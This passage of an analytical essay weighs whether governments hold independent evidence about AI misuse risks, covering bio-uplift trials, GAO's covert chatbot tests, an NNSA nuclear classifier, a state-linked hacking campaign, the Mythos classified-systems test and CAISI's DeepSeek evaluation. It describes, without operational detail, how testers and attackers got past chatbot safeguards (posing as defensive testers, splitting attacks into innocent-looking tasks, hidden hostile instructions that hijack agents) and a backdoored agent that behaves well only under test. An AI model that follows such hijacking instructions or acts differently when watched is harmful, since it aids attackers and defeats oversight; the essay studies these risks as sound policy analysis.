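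But a score measures only what the test covers. Neither Cybench nor LAB-Bench could have shown that fraud, or an attack on a power station's control systems, was the more urgent problem. The US institute recognised some of the gaps. It listed social engineering (tricking people into granting access), customised malware and evading a network's defences among the cyber skills it had yet to measure. That list reflected the institute's own judgment about what mattered.

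Practical limits may explain much of the borrowing. The institutes had access to each model for only a short time before release, and a public benchmark lets an agency start at once and compare its scores with other people's. A funder that pays for good tests of two dangers makes those dangers easier to study than others, without having to persuade any official that they are the most important ones.

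The US institute also borrowed benchmarks in other areas. For AI development it used MLAgentBench, another Stanford benchmark, which Percy Liang, the leader of the Cybench project, co-authored. For the safeguards on Claude it used HarmBench, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped to create. Every benchmark it used in the joint tests was therefore already public, and at least three of the four had some connection to the funder or its grantees. Officials from the NSA and CISA did contribute their own judgment to the o1 test, by reading transcripts of the models' work on Cybench and giving opinions on how realistic the puzzles were.

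### Tests that the institutes built

The British institute had begun to build tests earlier. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes April tests of publicly available models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, safeguards and capacity to act autonomously. Those tests came three months before the Stanford grant and four before the Cybench paper, which cites the British work and notes that outsiders could not run its tests. Britain also released Inspect, the software it used to test models. By the end of the year the US institute was using Inspect to run Cybench, so some of the borrowing was between governments.

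By the time of the joint tests, the British cyber set had 47 tasks. Fifteen came from a competition run by students at New York University. Specialists inside and outside UK AISI wrote the other 32 privately, partly to represent plausible kinds of misuse and partly so that models could not have seen the answers in training. US AISI and UK AISI describe a British scheme with nine areas of cyber skill, including social engineering and knowledge of critical national infrastructure, and levels of ability up to that of a well-resourced state. UK AISI did not test either model's knowledge of infrastructure and had no tasks at the two state levels, but it had decided for itself what a full assessment should cover. It also wrote its own set of 14 tasks on software, AI development and general reasoning.

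People who write a test privately can still think like everyone else. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI and helped to found GovAI, so she knew the developers' and philanthropists' concerns well. The tests still provided new evidence about the models, which could have contradicted what she or her former colleagues expected.

UK AISI has since moved beyond puzzles and questionnaires. In a later report on trends in AI, it found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. It had also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI have also worked with OpenAI to attack its safeguards against biological misuse and to look for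 security flaws in its products. Skilled staff and access to the company's systems are more useful for such work than a benchmark.

Premise 3 is therefore largely true of the US institute's published tests in 2024, but much less true of the British institute's. Neither institute's published results measure uplift.

### The charge of propaganda

*Propaganda or Science*, a November 2023 essay by a writer using the name 1a3orn, attacked the evidence that AI models could help bioterrorists. The debate at the time was about open models, which anyone can download and alter, including by removing their safeguards. GovAI and others had argued in a policy paper that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. The essay objected that Open Philanthropy had funded biological studies cited in support of such arguments, and that the studies had no control group. Nobody had attempted the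 same task with only the internet and textbooks, so the studies could not show uplift.

One of these studies, by Gopal and colleagues, used a hackathon in which participants pretended to be planning a biological attack and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain a dangerous virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version that the researchers had altered to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. But the researchers acknowledged that enough information was already online, and that participants had wasted considerable time on the model's mistakes. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could have supplied the missing answer. That is a reasonable way to test what information a model can provide, but it shows much less about what a novice would have got from it.

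A co-author of the hackathon paper replied that its main claim was about future models. He thought Llama 2 probably did help more than a search engine, but was quite unsure, and said a controlled study like the one RAND was then running could help settle the question. The team was revising the paper to separate present from future risks more clearly. Co-authors of the GovAI policy paper likewise said it had not claimed that existing models were already too risky. The essayist accepted that he should have paid more attention to this distinction, but thought the paper also blurred it by discussing distant models and then recommending policies that would start soon.

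The authors' reply works better as an answer to the accusation that they misrepresented current models than as a defense of the experiment. If Llama 2 was not the danger, a small test of it without a control group could show little about how dangerous its successors would be.

Another researcher at SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the hackathon, raised the harder problem that some people who work on biological risk have seen evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. He admitted that people can misread secret evidence, and that secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct. The essayist answered that anyone who wants new laws because of secret information should be especially careful with the evidence they do make public. That seems right, and it applies to security agencies as well as to charities.

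### Studies with a control group

The RAND study that found no substantial increase in biological risk did have a control group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published it in January 2024, within three months of the essay. They had small teams role-play planning a biological attack over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In an interim report the previous October, the same researchers had warned that language models could help with planning an attack. Comparing the results with those of teams that had no model made their findings less alarming.

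The main comparison in RAND's study included about a dozen teams, so it could have missed a modest effect. The study also tested plans, which may look good on paper but fail in a laboratory. It still counts against the idea that the funder's money dictated results. Another such case is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also supported. *Propaganda or Science* itself relied on a researcher there for the claim that knowledge is not the main barrier to making a biological weapon.

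Not all RAND researchers have been reassuring. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a paper with a RAND report number, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing assessments were too optimistic. Many experts think that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, skills learned by doing that can't easily be put into words. Brent and McKelvey replied that people without formal training have completed complex technical tasks, as a Norwegian extremist did when he made explosives in 2011. They judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide users through producing a live virus. They assessed the models' answers but did not test whether a beginner could follow them.

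In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site divided 153 people with little relevant experience into two groups. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

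A sceptic about AI-assisted bioweapons could fairly call this the best evidence available, since it measured hands-on work, but the result is imprecise because so few people finished in either group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to about six in favour of the group with models. If 6% of beginners succeed without help, an improvement of six points would nearly double their number. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers' later analysis, which pooled the tasks, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

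The trial's results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 give beginners a very large benefit. They don't show what later models can do, or how much a model helps a trained biologist, who might need advice on only one or two difficult steps. They weaken Brent and McKelvey's argument, because nearly all the beginners failed to finish even with newer models than those Brent and McKelvey considered.

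### The fivefold forecast

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy has funded, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the risk of epidemics caused by humans, deliberately or by accident. The typical specialist put the chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell back to 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on models and on the sale of synthetic DNA.

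Most respondents had thought such a model was still years away, but Coefficient Giving pointed out that models reached some of these capabilities only months after the survey. It used the forecast in an essay encouraging other donors to support AI safety. The essay did not mention RAND's null result, though Berger and Oehlsen had cited it in an earlier essay in the same series. The organisation was therefore not hiding the result, but donors who read only the later essay would have had a one-sided picture.

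The specialists had to guess both how often such epidemics would happen anyway, with very few past cases to guide them, and how far a good test score would translate into help for someone causing one. The later trial bears on the second guess. If novices gain little from models that do well on written tests, a good score should raise the risk by less, at least for novices. The forecast could still be right if most of the extra danger comes from people who already have laboratory skills.

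The survey also depended on other grantees of its funder, Open Philanthropy. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had led the work on the troubleshooting test. A model's score on their test triggered a forecast that another grantee had collected, and the funder then cited the forecast to raise money. Each step may have been sound, since the specialists were free to say that a high score would change nothing and the superforecasters had no need to please anyone in biosecurity. But an official should not count the test, the forecast and the funder's warning as three separate pieces of evidence.

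### The auditors' covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, has produced evidence that shows no sign of relying on this network. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reported that all four had provided information that could help someone to plan an attack. Two had helped to plan a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two had helped to plan attacks on the electrical grid, one using a drone and one using firearms. Each test took less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, but the investigators got round them with common techniques.

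The GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and that some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that the investigators had also filled out the plans with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that this made it hard to tell what ChatGPT had contributed.

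Anthropic's objection was more serious. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the company pointed out that the GAO had no baseline without a chatbot and so had not measured uplift. *Propaganda or Science* had made the same criticism of the philanthropists' studies three years earlier. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. That is hard to reconcile with its own summary, which said the chatbots had turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". According to MeriTalk, the GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies.

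The test did show that in spring 2026 a determined user could get past the safeguards on all four products, which anyone can buy. No control group is needed to show this. Companies say they have improved since. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's answers and reported more refusals, but the GAO did not verify this.

The GAO's auditors tested for a vehicle bomb and physical attacks on the grid, not for biological, chemical or cyber threats. The main scaling policies have no separate threshold for either. A car bomb, for instance, would not meet OpenAI's requirement that a danger be new. The GAO therefore chose its subject more independently than the US institute had in 2024, but its results don't show whether the shared list puts the right threats at the top.

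## What the state knows that others do not

The GAO's auditors tested products that anyone can buy, so a newspaper with enough time and money could have run the same test. The best reply to the sceptic starts with weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, which can do things no newspaper could. Judging how far a model would help someone build a bomb or break into a network requires some facts that are secret by law and others that only spies collect. Developers and philanthropists have to guess at these facts. When officials who have them still rank the same threats highest, they are doing more than repeating the guess, because what they know could have shown it to be wrong.

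The reply assumes that officials have useful secrets about these particular threats and that they used them. Both assumptions are more plausible for some threats than for others.

### Weapons, attackers and weak points

Some secrets concern how to make weapons. The United States ran a biological weapons programme from 1943 to 1969 and has carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, so its laboratories know which steps trained, well-funded scientists failed at. This matters for measuring uplift, because a model helps most at the step where people usually fail. An outsider who doesn't know that step may design a difficult and expensive test of the wrong step.

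Other secrets concern attackers' intentions. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described his country's huge biological weapons programme, which breached a treaty it had signed. Nobody could have learned this from scientific journals. But agencies are less good at spotting small groups. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack surprised American intelligence agencies, and a presidential commission found in 2005 that they had underestimated al-Qaeda's work on biological weapons. It also found that they had overestimated Iraq's biological weapons.

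Governments also keep their own weak points secret, since an attacker could use a list of poorly defended networks or of diseases for which the country has no vaccine. Officials may say little even about ordinary faults. When an internal NSA network for classified messages went down in 2026, the agency mentioned routine maintenance but gave no further details of the cause, according to the Associated Press's *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). Knowing these weak points helps in estimating the damage an attack would do, but helps much less in estimating whether an AI model could assist an attacker.

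The state's advantage is greatest for nuclear weapons, where governments hold almost all the important technical knowledge. It is smaller in biology, where scientists publish most of what they learn, and in computer security, where private companies write most of the software and run most of the networks.

### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government document, and stays secret until the government declassifies it.

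A full test of a model's nuclear knowledge would need questions about each stage of making a weapon, along with the correct answers. A company without security clearances may not have those answers, and without them it couldn't tell a workable design from a plausible mistake. If its physicists worked the answers out themselves, they would have created Restricted Data. The model's replies could also be a legal problem, because a correct one might be classified.

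How far the law reaches is uncertain. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. A company may test a model on published physics, but it wouldn't know how much of the real problem its test covered.

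In 1964, as an experiment, the government's Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Secrecy had not prevented capable people from producing a design, even without AI, but only someone with access to real weapons data could tell whether they had succeeded.

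Anthropic got this kind of help from the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, in a partnership that began in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous answers from it. They then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about making a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff.

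Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the company tested the classifier on invented prompts. It took examples from the agency and generated more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the classifier's labels.

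When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

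Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter, because almost everyone who discusses nuclear subjects with a chatbot has a harmless reason. Suppose that 100 in every million such conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it found false alarms, some of them from users who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

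The NNSA supplied the signs of danger and had the authority to say which labels were correct. A private company could not have done either, so this is a clear case of official knowledge improving a safeguard. But the published percentages measure how well a program sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone make a bomb, which an official would need to know before ranking the threat.

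The agency that examined Claude also had an interest in using it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency had been working with Anthropic on ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. A government that hopes to use a product has good reason to look for its faults, but it may also be reluctant to publish them.

Nuclear weapons are an odd case for both sides of the dispute, because the state knows most about them but developers' policies give them the least weight. Anthropic's current thresholds don't cover them, and OpenAI treats them as a subject for research. One obvious reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. Anyone can assess this reason without a security clearance.

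### Testing on classified networks

The NNSA's work with Anthropic involved only one agency, but the TRAINS taskforce, which CAISI chairs, was meant to bring such knowledge together from across the government. When it began work in November 2024, its members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They agreed to work together on new tests and benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

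Besides CBRN and cyber threats, the taskforce covers critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CISA is responsible for critical infrastructure and the Pentagon for conventional weapons, so these two topics probably came from the agencies themselves. This is some evidence that the state has priorities of its own. It is weaker evidence of secret knowledge, because agencies usually propose topics they are responsible for, whether or not they have secret information about them.

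In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit its new mandate. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model was able to do rather than how reliably it refused.

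NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. The classified material would probably come from CAISI's partner agencies. For example, a weapons laboratory could run a model on a closed network, ask it about the step where most weapon-makers fail, and check its answers against classified records. The laboratory could not safely send the same questions to a company, because the questions would reveal which step was the difficult one.

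This arrangement removes the main practical obstacle to the state forming its own judgment. It is too early to say how much the agencies have used it, because the agreements are recent and any classified results would stay secret. The agencies also depend on companies to provide the models, at least the versions without safeguards.

### Who sees an attack first

The claim that the state knows more is weaker for cyber threats. When people use a commercial model in an attack, their requests are stored on the developer's computers, where the developer can read them and an intelligence agency ordinarily cannot. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort money, and that Claude had helped choose what to take and how much to demand. The company also reported that North Koreans had used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies,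 and that another criminal had used it to build ransomware for sale (The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*).

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case. It said it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Its operators told Claude they were doing defensive security tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

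Anthropic discovered all this from its own users' activity. An intelligence agency might already have known about the group, but it would have had difficulty learning what the group was asking Claude to do, and so how much of the attack was automated. That evidence is needed to judge how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities. But a company's private evidence can be as hard to check as a government's, and some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to confirm its account.

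Sometimes a company knows about weaknesses in a government's own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government about a June breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Unless Australian officials had already noticed the breach, they went about three months without knowing about it. A government in that position learns about the threat when a company decides to report it, and may base its later warnings on the company's evidence.

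Intelligence agencies still have two advantages over developers. A developer sees only what people do with its own products, so it has no record of a careful attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately. An agency already watching that attacker may notice. It may also know who the attacker works for and what else they are planning, which a developer has to infer from a few accounts.

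But agencies can misidentify attackers too. Early in 1998, someone broke into almost two dozen American military computer systems while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. According to *Nervous System*, a column by the consulting firm BRG, the common assumption was that Saddam Hussein was responsible. Investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli.

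Developers and agencies therefore each have part of the evidence about cyberattacks, and they also exchange people. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had set up an advisory council whose members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting secretary of defence. Such advisers have to keep the secrets they learned in office, but they can tell a company which dangers deserve attention. If the company and the government later agree, some of the company's views may have come from government.

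### Mythos and the classified systems

Anthropic has withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. If this was accurate, the government had learned something about AI and cyber misuse that no charity could have found out.

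Warner was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, and Rudd was not there to confirm or correct him. The committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, and has no transcript. The longest written version of the remark is in a blog post, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*. In that version, Warner also said "thank God it was Anthropic" and warned against relying on voluntary tests when a less ethical company might have the same technology. He was arguing for compulsory testing, so he had a reason to choose the most striking description he had heard.

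An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. This did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time, since exploiting a vulnerability is harder than finding one (NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

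The official and Senator Warner may have got their information from the same briefing, in which case they count as one source for whatever they agree on. But the official contradicted the most alarming part of Warner's account, which gives outsiders a reason to prefer the narrower claim.

Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, also advised against taking the words literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not having said so in his article (Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*). He was inferring this, since he had not seen the test either. Virtual Uncle suggested that the agencies had attacked copies of their networks, while The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) described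 tests on the agencies' own classified environments. Nobody has published what access Mythos started with, which matters because a model that starts inside a network with a map of it has a far easier task than one that starts on the public internet.

The narrower claim is plausible because public evidence supports it. UK AISI had judged Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computers than any other model it had tested. In earlier evaluations, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. If the claim is true, the secret exercise showed that the state's most carefully protected networks also have flaws that a model can find quickly.

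It would provide less evidence about uplift. More than a hundred security specialists and executives told the government that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The NSA could test this by giving the same task to its usual red team, with and without a rival model. Warner contrasted weeks with hours, which implies some comparison with people, but neither he nor the official gave details. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell how much of the speed came from Mythos and how much from its users' skill and access.

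### What the secrets change

Official secrets could affect which threats are on the list, how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, or how testers measure that capability. Evidence that secrets affected the list would most weaken the sceptic's case.

The clearest evidence that the state has special knowledge concerns tests. The NNSA told Anthropic which signs to look for and checked its labels, but both already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Officials had included nuclear weapons in the 2023 executive order's definition for reasons that don't depend on classified information. Similarly, the NSA and CISA staff who commented on how realistic the Cybench puzzles were could help interpret a score, but cyber misuse had been a widely recognized threat for years.

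Classified information may also be starting to affect the thresholds for safeguards. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, requires officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, according to a committee chairman in a hearing transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Evidence like that from the Mythos exercise could inform this process. If a model can find vulnerabilities in well-defended networks within hours, officials might reasonably want safeguards earlier than they would if only neglected networks were at risk. A developer without access to the well-defended networks could not make that judgment on the same evidence.

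There is no clear public example of a secret finding that put an AI threat on the government's list or removed one. This supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because such a finding would be secret even if its effect were public. The Commerce Department could in principle have been acting on classified tests that found little danger when it left loss of control out of CAISI's mandate in 2025, but the change of administration is a simpler explanation. Similarly, the NNSA's tests might have reassured Anthropic enough to leave nuclear weapons out of its current thresholds, but so might the difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium.

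Secret tests could still change the list later. If a weapons laboratory found that the best models repeatedly fail at the one step that defeats most amateurs, officials would have a reason to give AI-assisted weapons a lower priority, even if they first took the concern from someone else. Officials would have to publish that conclusion for it to help anyone outside government. They have a reason to keep quiet about a model that fails at the step as well as one that succeeds, because announcing the failure might tell attackers which step to work on.

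### Judgments that outsiders cannot check

An official who has read the secret evidence can look for errors, ask how the testers chose their questions and find out where each claim came from. A foundation officer who has heard only the conclusion knows only that someone in government is worried.

The official's conclusion may also rest on a common source that nobody outside government can see. Before the Iraq war, American agencies judged that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Much of their evidence came from one informant, known as Curveball, whose stories reached them through German intelligence and turned out to be false. People who heard the same warning from several senior officials could not know how much of it came from one man. In 2025 Warner himself said that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been "inflated and cherry-picked", and that the government had ignored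 analysts who had doubts (Augusta Free Press).

Political pressure can have a similar effect. When General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2025, Senator Mark Warner's office linked this to an agency assessment that contradicted the president's account of damage to Iran's nuclear programme. That link is the interpretation of a senator from the opposing party. But analysts could become more cautious without proof of it, and outsiders reading a later assessment can't tell whether they did.

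A simple calculation shows roughly how much these doubts matter. Suppose secret evidence makes an agency right 95% of the time about whether a threat is grave. An observer who starts with even odds and fully trusts the agency should be 95% confident after it calls the threat grave. Now suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the agency would have called it grave whatever its evidence showed, because of politics or because it was repeating someone else. The probability that the agency calls the threat grave is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96 if it is grave, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it is not. The first probability is four times the second, so her confidence should rise only to 80%.

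For her, a yes from the agency is then no stronger evidence than a yes from an open and trustworthy judge who is right only 80% of the time. If she thought the chance of an automatic yes was one in two, her confidence would rise only to 65%, or to 67% if the agency's secret evidence were perfect. Some assurance that the agency was willing to say no would help her more than better secret evidence.

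Declassification can provide that assurance, though usually too late for the decision at hand. In 1997 the NSA's red team attacked the American military's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. According to BRG, the team also found what looked like real foreign spies in the networks, and the NSA's director kept the discovery to himself. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, asked for records of the exercise and at first received only heavily redacted slides. It later found that the Pentagon had released eight documents to another applicant, the retired officer who had led the red team. This was about twenty years after the exercise, and at the same pace the public would read about the Mythos tests in the 2040s.

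Outsiders have sometimes confirmed a secret judgment. After people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a biological weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that believable. An independent team visited the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 it published evidence that the spores had come from a military site. The agencies had been right, but for fifteen years outsiders had no good way to distinguish their judgment from a mistaken one, such as the agencies' later judgment about Iraq.

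Someone with a security clearance and a different employer can check sooner. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can do this, but they can't share all they learn. Warner could tell the public that a test had taken place, but he could not show the evidence, and his listeners soon disagreed about what his remark meant. Allied governments can also repeat a test with their own staff. In June 2026, however, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and UK AISI lost access to them. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, allies kept the earlier preview version of Mythos, so they could still check some American claims about it.

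Officials can also release some of what they know in a form others can use. The NNSA kept its weapons data secret but gave Anthropic a list of indicators, and Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers. A company that applies the indicators will learn whether they flag worrying conversations or mostly students and people following the news, but it won't know whether the agency left an important indicator off the list.

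## Where the state's priorities differ

Governments have duties and ambitions that developers and philanthropists don't share, so officials can bring something new to the debate on AI risk even without secret information. A defence department worries about losing software it depends on in a war, and an interior ministry worries about fraud. Orders and budgets are a better guide to these priorities than speeches, because they use up staff and money that officials could have used elsewhere.

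### Six tasks for CAISI

The US Department of Commerce gave CAISI six tasks in June 2025. Only one, evaluating AI abilities that may endanger national security, mentioned biological, chemical and cyber threats. The others were to write guidelines on making AI systems secure, compare American systems with those of adversaries, develop tests with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and work on backdoors, foreign influence and foreign regulation. Developers' scaling policies have no thresholds for how popular a foreign rival is or what a foreign regulator demands.

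The department called the three threats examples of "demonstrable risks". Had officials applied "demonstrable" strictly, their list might have been different. Cyber misuse would have qualified, because models were already solving hacking puzzles. The evidence on biology was much thinner. RAND had found no substantial increase in risk, and the large trial of hands-on laboratory work was still months from publication. Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, but only as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with biological weapons. Either officials had evidence they didn't publish, or they kept biology because it was already on the list.

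The department dropped loss of control from the mandate by name, but the task of finding backdoors, which it included for its own reasons, covers part of the same technical problem. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, imagined a hostile state building an AI agent that gives correct answers during CAISI's tests and does serious harm after its release. To catch such an agent, testers would have to find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, which researchers worried about loss of control also want to know.

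### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

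The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

The larger differences were in security. In a hijacking test, the tester gives an AI agent an ordinary job, such as sorting email, and hides a hostile instruction in something the agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hostile instruction. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. CAISI also found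 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI's choice of subject seems to be the state's own, since no philanthropist had ranked the hijacking of a company's email assistant near the top of a list of catastrophes. But none of its main findings was about uplift for biological or chemical weapons. The 94% figure is the closest because it concerns misuse, though it matters less for a model that people can download and alter. CAISI reported weak defences, which may result from haste or cost-cutting, but did not report a deliberate backdoor.

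The Commerce Department also had a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, and he has directed CAISI to pursue American dominance of technical standards. A gap as large as 94% to 8% is unlikely to be due to wording, but given that mandate, CAISI had little reason to look for tests on which DeepSeek would win. A published finding that embarrassed an American company would be stronger evidence of CAISI's independence.

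### A classified test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a review of new AI models before release. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the development of a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
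2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that standard.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
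5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Every step is voluntary, and the order bars using the section to require a licence or clearance.

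The review does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), called this omission conspicuous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find a problem. The report also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would therefore know that the government could pressure it in other ways.

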